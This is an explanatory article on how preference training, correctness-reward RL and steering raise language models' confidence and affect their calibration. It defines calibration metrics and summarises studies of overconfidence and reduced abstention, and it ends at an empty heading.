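# Do interventions that make language models more confident damage their calibration?

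## What confidence and calibration mean in a language model

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one to add to the text. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of writing. They then change it to make it, for example, a better assistant or better at solving math problems. Many of these later changes also make the model more confident: it puts most of its probability on fewer answers, writes "95% certain" where it used to write "70%", or declines fewer questions.

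A model that has become better at arithmetic should be more confident about arithmetic. Rising confidence is a concern when it outpaces accuracy, because people use a model's confidence to decide which of its answers to check.

An *intervention* is any deliberate change to a trained model, whether by further training or by altering its internal state while it runs. The question is whether interventions that raise a model's confidence also damage its *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual example that if a model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. They also found that a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. A 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a 5-layer network of an older design, but its average confidence was well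 above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

A language model has several possible confidence scores, which often differ, whereas an image classifier has one obvious score, the probability it assigns to its chosen label.

### Two meanings of a confident internal state

When researchers call a model's internal state confident, they may mean that its output distribution has low *entropy*. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

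$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th possible output. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum. A model that gives one option 97% and the rest 1% each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. *Sharpening* is the move from the first condition toward the second, with the probability going to outputs that the model already favoured.

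The other meaning of confidence is a state inside the network before it computes probabilities. The network passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and the running list is the *residual stream*. The list defines a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Some properties of the text, or of how the model processes it, vary along a single direction in that space, so a simple classifier or regression, called a *probe*, can estimate them from the activations. A model is confident in this sense when its activations lie far along a direction that tracks certainty.

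Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found such directions in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). They asked each question 50 times, recorded how often the model got it right, and trained a probe to predict that fraction from the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although they had prompted the model only for an answer, without mentioning confidence. They then trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state. It also worked, but its direction was nearly orthogonal to the first probe's, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

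The near-perfect right angle shows only that the two directions are unrelated, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. "The confidence direction" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean the direction that tracks how likely the model is to be right or the one that tracks how sure it will sound, and an intervention can push along the second without affecting the first.

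Neither direction has to match the entropy of the output, either. The network computes its output probabilities from the activations, but a shift in the activations may change the wording of a later confidence rating without changing the probabilities of the answer.

### Four confidence signals

From outside, an observer can read four kinds of *confidence signal*.

*Token-probability confidence* is calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in its answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so five tokens at 0.9 each give a confidence of 0.59. Other papers take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 for the same five tokens.

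*Sample agreement* is the share of a model's repeated answers to the same question that agree. If seven of ten sampled answers name Lyon, the model's confidence in Lyon is 70%. Equivalent wordings need to be grouped, because answers can vary between "Lyon" and "the city of Lyon" without disagreeing. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) use a second model to do this grouping before they add up the probabilities.

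*Stated confidence*, known in the literature as verbalized confidence, is the certainty the model expresses in words or as a number. *Abstention* is declining to answer a question, and *coverage* is the share of questions the model answers.

These signals can move separately because different parts of the computation produce them. A stated confidence of "95%" is generated text, and training can make a model more likely to write it after any answer. Abstention depends on a threshold as well as a level of confidence, so a model may start to answer more questions because its confidence has risen or because the threshold has dropped. Token probability is less informative in models that reason at length before they answer. The reasoning has usually determined the final answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer tokens get a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

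Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer and then a request for a confidence rating. By altering activations at one position and one layer at a time, they found that the information behind the rating builds up in the middle layers at the line break just after the answer, and that the model retrieves it from there when writing the rating. Changes at the position from which the model had produced the answer had no effect on the rating. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. This suggests that the model computes its stated confidence separately from the token probabilities, after the answer is complete.

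The results were somewhat different in a companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which used four-option questions. A probe placed just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. This is probably because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the candidate answers, so the model can start evaluating them before it commits to one. The two confidence measures still correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict when the model would abstain, even after controlling for the other, in all four models tested (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B).

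Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that small open models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their token-probability confidence on difficult ten-option exam questions, which they answered correctly 16 to 29% of the time. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence with abstention in five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. They could then answer or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that acted on 90% confidence would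 always answer. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more. Stated confidence and willingness to answer should rise together, but their correlation was close to zero (−0.07).

Even a single measure of confidence can give different values for the same answer, depending on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the token probability of the same answers in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which also asked for a confidence rating. The probabilities after the original prompt were also much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. An experimenter who uses different prompts before and after an intervention could therefore find a large change in confidence that the intervention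 did not cause.

### Four ways of changing the model

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs and leaves its trained parameters alone. To build the vector, researchers usually average the activations over examples that show a property, average them again over examples that lack it, and subtract. They then replace the activation $h$ at some layer with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

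where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. The later layers process the altered state as if it were their normal input, and for that reason, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the same vector can have different effects in different contexts.

*Preference training* starts from human judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It rewards answers that people prefer, and people can prefer an answer partly for its confident tone.

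*Correctness-reward RL* is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a right final answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In GRPO, a common version, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess scores 1 even without sound reasoning, and an honest "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

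*Confidence-reward RL* trains a model without using correct answers. It rewards the model for its own certainty, for example for low entropy or for agreement with the majority of its own samples. Researchers hope that the model's favoured answers are right often enough for it to learn from them. This training aims directly at higher confidence, which is a by-product of the other methods, except for some steering vectors that are applied temporarily to raise it.

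Most experiments with these methods use open models with a few billion to a few tens of billions of parameters, which are small compared with current commercial systems. Steering and probing require access to a model's activations, and the companies that run the largest models rarely provide that access.

### Calibration, discrimination and how to measure them

Suppose a model answers $n$ questions. For question $i$, let $c_i$ be its confidence, between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that

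$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

No finite set of questions can establish this for every value of $p$, so in practice researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

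Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group. The best possible ECE is zero. ECE depends somewhat on the grouping. For example, one set of probe scores in the study by Ghosh and colleagues had an ECE of 0.034 with ten groups and 0.050 with fifteen.

*Discrimination* is a different virtue. It is the ability of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

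$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

$R$ and $W$ are the sets of right and wrong answers, and $n_R$ and $n_W$ are their sizes. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means that the confidence carries no information about which answers are right. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving them all doesn't change it.

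The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The score reflects both qualities at once, which makes it useful for ranking models but makes it harder to tell what is wrong with a particular model.

### Three models and one hundred questions

A small example shows how the measures come apart. Three models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right.

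Model A gives a confidence of 90% on 50 of the questions and gets 45 of those right. On the other 50 it gives 30% and gets 15 right. Model B gives the same answers, but with 99% confidence on the first 50 and 90% on the rest. Model C gives 60% confidence on every question.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| B | 99% and 90% | 0.345 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
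| C | always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

For A, confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is zero. For B, the gaps are 9 points in the first group and 60 in the second, and weighting each by half gives an ECE of 0.345. The AUROC is calculated from the 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For A and B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs (45 × 35), the two are tied in 750, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 75. Counting each tie as half gives (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81. A and B have the same AUROC because their confidence scores rank the questions in the same order. For C, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

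Model B's confidence is on the wrong scale but still informative. If a batch of marked questions shows that B's "99%" answers are right 90% of the time and its "90%" answers 30% of the time, anyone can correct the numbers and recover Model A's confidence. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by a constant, is a common tool for this kind of repair. Model C is perfectly calibrated by the formal definition, not only by ECE, but its confidence is useless for finding errors because every answer has the same number, and no rescaling can fix that. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC and Brier score alongside ECE.

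The difference matters to a reviewer who has time to check only 50 answers. With A or B, the less confident half contains 35 of the 40 errors. With C, the reviewer can only choose at random and will find about 20. If the reviewer instead checks every answer with confidence below 80%, they again catch 35 errors with A, but they have to check all 100 answers with C, and with B they check none and miss all 40 errors. Damage to the scale alone can therefore be serious when people or software use the confidence numbers without correcting them, even though it is reversible.

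C's Brier score follows from a general identity. If a model has accuracy $p$ and always gives the same confidence $c$, then

$$\text{Brier} = p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

which is smallest at $c = p$, where it equals $p(1-p)$. For C this is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, uses the same constant forecast to show how the Brier score depends on the success rate. The figure is a useful yardstick, because a signal that scores worse than $p(1-p)$ does worse, as it stands, than no signal beyond the overall accuracy. B does: 0.33 against 0.24. The yardstick also moves. If training lifts accuracy from 60% to 80%, the constant forecast improves from 0.24 to 0.16, and nobody has become any better at telling which answers are wrong.

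A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits the Brier score into its parts:

$$\text{Brier} = p(1-p) + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}$$

Reliability, despite its name, is an error. It is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. Resolution is the average squared distance of each group's accuracy from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. A and B both have a resolution of 0.09, while C has none. B's reliability error of 0.18 accounts for the whole difference between B and A. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution does not depend on direction. A signal that is confident exactly when the answer is wrong therefore gets the maximum resolution, but its AUROC would be near 0.

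Real measurements come close to all three models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the stated probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events with those from a probe on its activations. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.756 and 0.758, but the ECE was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probability. The probe resembles A. The stated probability is a mild case of B, with forecasts stated at 93% coming true 70% of the time.

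Ghosh and colleagues found a case similar to C. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence after recalibration was better calibrated than sample agreement, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070. This was largely because it stayed close to the overall success rate, and its resolution was half that of sample agreement (0.032 against 0.064). Sample agreement had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. A constant forecast at the overall success rate would have scored 0.202, so stated confidence was still somewhat informative, but much less than its calibration suggested.

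A signal can also have both faults. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used correctness-reward RL to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require several facts, and it reached an accuracy of 63%. Its stated confidence then had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The formulas above give the same three figures for $p = 0.63$ and $c = 1$, so the results match those of a model that always states 100% confidence. For the same answers, token-probability confidence had a similar ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72. The two signals look about equally bad on ECE alone, but token-probability confidence still had most of its information about which answers were correct, while stated confidence had none.

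A confidence signal can have a good AUROC without reflecting anything about the particular model. Some questions are hard for every model, so a signal that tracked only difficulty would still separate right answers from wrong ones quite well. Wang and colleagues tested for this with successive snapshots of open models (Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Marin 8B) taken during their original training. They selected the questions that one snapshot answered correctly and another got wrong. Difficulty cannot help on these, because the question is the same and only the model has changed. For Marin 8B on trivia questions, the AUROC of sample agreement was 0.886 on the full set and 0.760 on the selected questions. A good part of the signal therefore followed the model's own knowledge, but some of what looks like self-assessment reflects the difficulty of the question. That part would survive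 an intervention, and would still indicate that a question was easy after the model had lost the ability to answer it.

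## Training on human preferences: surer wording and less varied answers

The best-known evidence that preference training can damage calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-4 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and compared the probabilities each version gave to answer options with how often those options were correct. The *base* model, which had only been trained to predict text, had an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the later training that includes RLHF, the ECE was 0.074. The two versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the change.

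Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had seen the same thing at Anthropic a year earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They mainly studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters, which were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In a quick extra experiment, they found that an assistant Anthropic had made from these models with RLHF was very poorly calibrated. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. This correction lowers a probability of 97% on one option, with 1% on each of three others, to 68%. Since the same constant worked for all three evaluations, the training seemed to have stretched the confidence scale, as in Model B above, and left most of the information in place. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a constant could not fix.

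### Which stage of training does the damage

Post-training has several stages, so comparing the models before and after it doesn't show which stage caused a change. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, using either a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

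There is a theoretical reason to suspect the preference stage. Suppose a model meets many questions that it cannot tell apart, and the right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to A. Pre-training and SFT both minimise the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, which averages

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

and is smallest at $q = 0.6$. If training instead pays 1 for each right answer, the average reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which keeps growing until $q = 1$. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, develop the first half of this into a theory of why base models are calibrated at all: a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment, and pre-training should not leave such easy gains unused. Nothing comparable holds for a model that maximises reward.

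They tested the idea on sample agreement by drawing 50 answers to each question from models of 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters and grouping the answers by meaning. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in almost every case, and size made little difference. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In the most useful comparison, which covered three versions of Mistral-7B (the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT and DPO), only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compared, and *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.25 on medical questions for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and DPO.

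The size of the damage varies a great deal between model families. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, using token probabilities:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
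| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

For both Gemma models, the ECE after post-training is close to the share of wrong answers, as it would be if the model put nearly all its probability on one option every time. Most of the increase in ECE remained when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues removed the chat format (the markers that divide a conversation into turns), so the training is the main cause. But the companies that made these models combined several kinds of post-training, so the table can't show whether training on human preferences in particular caused the increase.

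*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than their base versions, on three measures of confidence and across model sizes. This is hard to reconcile with the Qwen3 rows in the table. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the result of such a comparison may depend on the prompts, but this is a guess.

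The damage also depends on how confidence is measured. According to *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. At the time, asking models to state their confidence seemed to be a way around the problem.

### Why reward models favour confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified the reward model as a likely source of overconfidence in models' stated confidence. They first asked two pairs of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. The SFT versions used a range of ratings, while the versions trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

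To see whether reward models encourage this, they took about 3,000 pairs of responses, each with one that raters had preferred and one they had rejected. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. On the unmodified pairs, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the preferred response higher 92% of the time. When two responses were identical except for the confidence line, it scored the more confident version higher for 97% of the preferred responses, which is reasonable, but it also did so for 87% of the rejected ones, which shows a bias towards high confidence. When the rejected response had high confidence and the preferred one had low confidence, ArmoRM scored the rejected one higher 59% of the time, up from 8% without the added lines. A DPO model, which can serve as a reward model, had a much milder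 bias, favouring high confidence on 59% of the rejected responses.

Few of the preference pairs used to train reward models contain numerical confidence ratings, so the bias probably carries over from a more general dislike of hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that another reward model gave average scores of 4.0 to plain statements, 0.8 to statements expressing certainty, and −1.9 to statements expressing doubt. The highest-scoring style therefore leaves out doubt without insisting on certainty. Raising the sampling temperature to its maximum did not bring the hedges back, so adjusting the temperature, which worked on Kadavath and colleagues' token probabilities, does not fix the wording.

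Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model on responses with added confidence lines, using the loss

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $h$ and $l$ stand for high and low stated confidence. The loss is small when high confidence raises the score of good responses and lowers the score of bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

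$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the response without its confidence line, $\Delta$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. A response one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For a response one point below average, the gain and loss are swapped.

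Neither correction requires knowing which answers are true. This makes them easy to apply but also limits them, since "good" means only that the reward model scored the response highly. Another weakness of the PPO-C bonus is that it is proportional to $s - 0.5$, so a model that fully maximised it would state only 100% or 0% confidence.

They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with each method and tested them on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, without reasoning:

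| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse than SFT alone, but in their figures ECE fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons. Adding a model's accuracy and ECE gives its average stated confidence if it is overconfident in every group of answers. By that measure, confidence rose in all 24 comparisons, though never by much more than two points. Accuracy often rose by more, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

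The row with requests for confidence is a better test of the mechanism because ordinary PPO training prompts rarely request a confidence rating, which leaves the reward model few ratings to score. In this row, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts requested a rating, and the uncorrected reward model scored the results. After this training, Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence (by the same sum) was between 98.8% and 100% on all six sets when it answered directly, and its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52. The model had learned to give the top rating whatever the question. The effect on Mistral-7B was smaller.

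Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-C lowered ECE in all 24 cases and PPO-M in 23, with little loss of accuracy. They improved discrimination much less. On a set of science questions, PPO-M gave Mistral-7B an excellent ECE of 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to the case of Model C. A version of the correction for DPO did better in some cases. For Mistral-7B on grade-school maths problems with reasoning, it cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.19 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data reached 0.35 and 0.60, so the extra data explains part of the gain.

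### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

A chat model normally rates an answer that it has just given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. They gave the chat versions of their six models a question with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. For MMLU, they tested all four options of every question. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was true or false, by a stated percentage, and by a choice of phrase from "very low" to "very high".

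Models gave the same answer more confidence when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the true-or-false probability, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases, and expected calibration error (ECE) was higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences in confidence were 8, 11 and 22 points. Llama 3.1 70B showed little difference for stated percentages (1.5 points) or phrases (2.5 points).

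Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Moving an answer into the user's message reduces the overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it.

The direction of the effect is surprising because chat models are known for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which would have raised their confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. That would be sensible if the model had worked out the answer, but it hadn't in the MMLU test, where the researchers presented each option in turn, including the three wrong ones, as the model's own. The percentage prompts also differed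 slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which could account for some of the gap on that measure. The experiment tested only chat models, so it doesn't show that preference training creates the bias.

### From typical text to fewer answers

Preference training can also make a model give the same answer more often, partly because of how raters choose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that, even when two responses are equally correct, raters tend to choose the one to which a base model assigns higher probability. A reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would reproduce this preference.

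A short calculation shows how the taste turns into sharpening. In the usual form of preference training, developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The best possible model under this objective gives an answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

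where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability and $r(y)$ is the reward. Suppose the raters' liking for typical text adds $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$ to the reward. For answers that are equally good otherwise,

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha/\beta$ is 1.4, an answer that started at 60%, with four other answers at 10% each, ends at 95%. The exponent is then 2.4, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 2.4. This is close to the factor of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used to reverse the change in their assistant.

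Reward maximisation also makes answers less varied when raters have no such preference. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies an answer's odds by 20, whether or not the advantage reflects a real difference between answers. RL that rewards correctness can narrow answers through the same exponential effect. SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow answers, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can be either too uniform or too varied after it.

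*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which chat models asked to choose uniformly at random among options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the odds favoured one option over the others by more than a million to one, which no temperature setting available in the commercial interfaces could correct. The paper traces this loss of variety to post-training.

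Evidence from everyday creative requests is more widely cited but harder to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses from each model to each prompt. They scored the similarity of the responses with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

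Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that 0.8 is a low bar because any two responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20 to 32% already exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real uniformity remains. For example, a river appeared in 90% of the responses about time from 43 of the original models. But people also compare time to a river, and neither study has a usable sample of human responses. These comparisons also did not set chat models against their own base versions, so they don't measure how much of the uniformity preference training caused.

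Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when prompts asked for something unexpected, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes a similar remedy, asking the model for several answers and their probabilities.

### What narrowing does to sample agreement

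Sharpening inflates sample agreement on factual questions. A model might get 60 of 100 questions right and give its most common answer 60% of the time on each. Like Model C, it has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. Training then raises the share from 60% to 95%. The most common answer to each question doesn't change, so accuracy stays at 60%, but the ECE rises to 0.35 and the Brier score to 0.24 + 0.35², or about 0.36. Someone who checks every answer with less than 80% agreement would check all 100 answers and catch the 40 errors before the training, but would check none afterwards.

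In principle, this damages only the scale. If training raises all probabilities to the same power, a question with 80% agreement generally stays ahead of one with 60%, and a correction can restore the old values. In practice, though, people estimate agreement from a handful of samples. With the exponent of 2.4 and four equally likely rival answers, 60% becomes 95% and 80% becomes 99.5%. Before the change, the top answer would typically appear in six of ten samples for the harder question and eight of ten for the easier one. After it, all ten samples agree about 59% of the time for the harder question and 95% of the time for the easier one. Most of the difference between the questions is lost in ties, so discrimination falls along with calibration unless people draw many more samples.

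None of this applies when only the style narrows. Suppose a model splits 90% of its probability equally among three phrasings of "Paris" and gives 10% to "Lyon". If training moves the whole 90% to one phrasing, the responses vary less, but grouping equivalent answers still gives Paris 90%. The token probability of the full sentence triples from 30% to 90%. Token-probability confidence in long answers can therefore rise when only the wording has changed. Calibration does not apply to the river metaphors, because a metaphor has no right answer.

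Even narrowing the range of factual answers does not harm calibration if the model was underconfident before. Nakkiran and colleagues found such underconfidence in base models that reasoned step by step through grade-school maths problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others, so agreement among samples was well below accuracy. Sharpening the answer distribution would improve calibration on these problems. The chat models they tested were still underconfident on the same problems, but were overconfident on competition-level maths, where the most common answer was wrong more often.

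## Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers

Correctness-reward RL replaces human raters with a program that marks the final answers, usually to maths or programming problems. The program doesn't reward a confident tone, which removes one cause of overconfidence, but scoring answers as 1 or 0 introduces another.

### Why guessing pays

If a model has a chance $p$ of getting a problem right, answering earns an expected reward of $p$, while writing "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a guess with a 1% chance. In the test by Ghosh and colleagues, where a wrong answer lost two points, passing was better when the chance of being right was below two-thirds. A 1-or-0 reward lowers that threshold to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under any right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never a model's best response, whatever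 probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Most popular benchmarks use this kind of marking, so developers who choose between models by benchmark score add to the pressure to guess.

The argument applies to abstention but not to stated confidence. The marking program checks only the final answer, so "probably 42" and "certainly 42" earn the same reward. The reward therefore encourages neither overstated nor accurate confidence.

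In practice, models trained this way do abstain less. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, wrote maths problems that nobody could answer because information was missing or ambiguous. Standard RL could cut a model's refusals on these problems by more than 80%. When they made unanswerable problems 10% of the training set, refusals largely came back, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

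*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) changes the scoring instead, so that admitting uncertainty on a short factual question also scores 1. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It also lost some right answers, which lowered its overall accuracy by less than 15% of the earlier level. This reward has the opposite flaw, since a model could score 1 every time by always admitting uncertainty, though Qwen3-8B evidently did not learn to do that.

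### What the collapse proof leaves out

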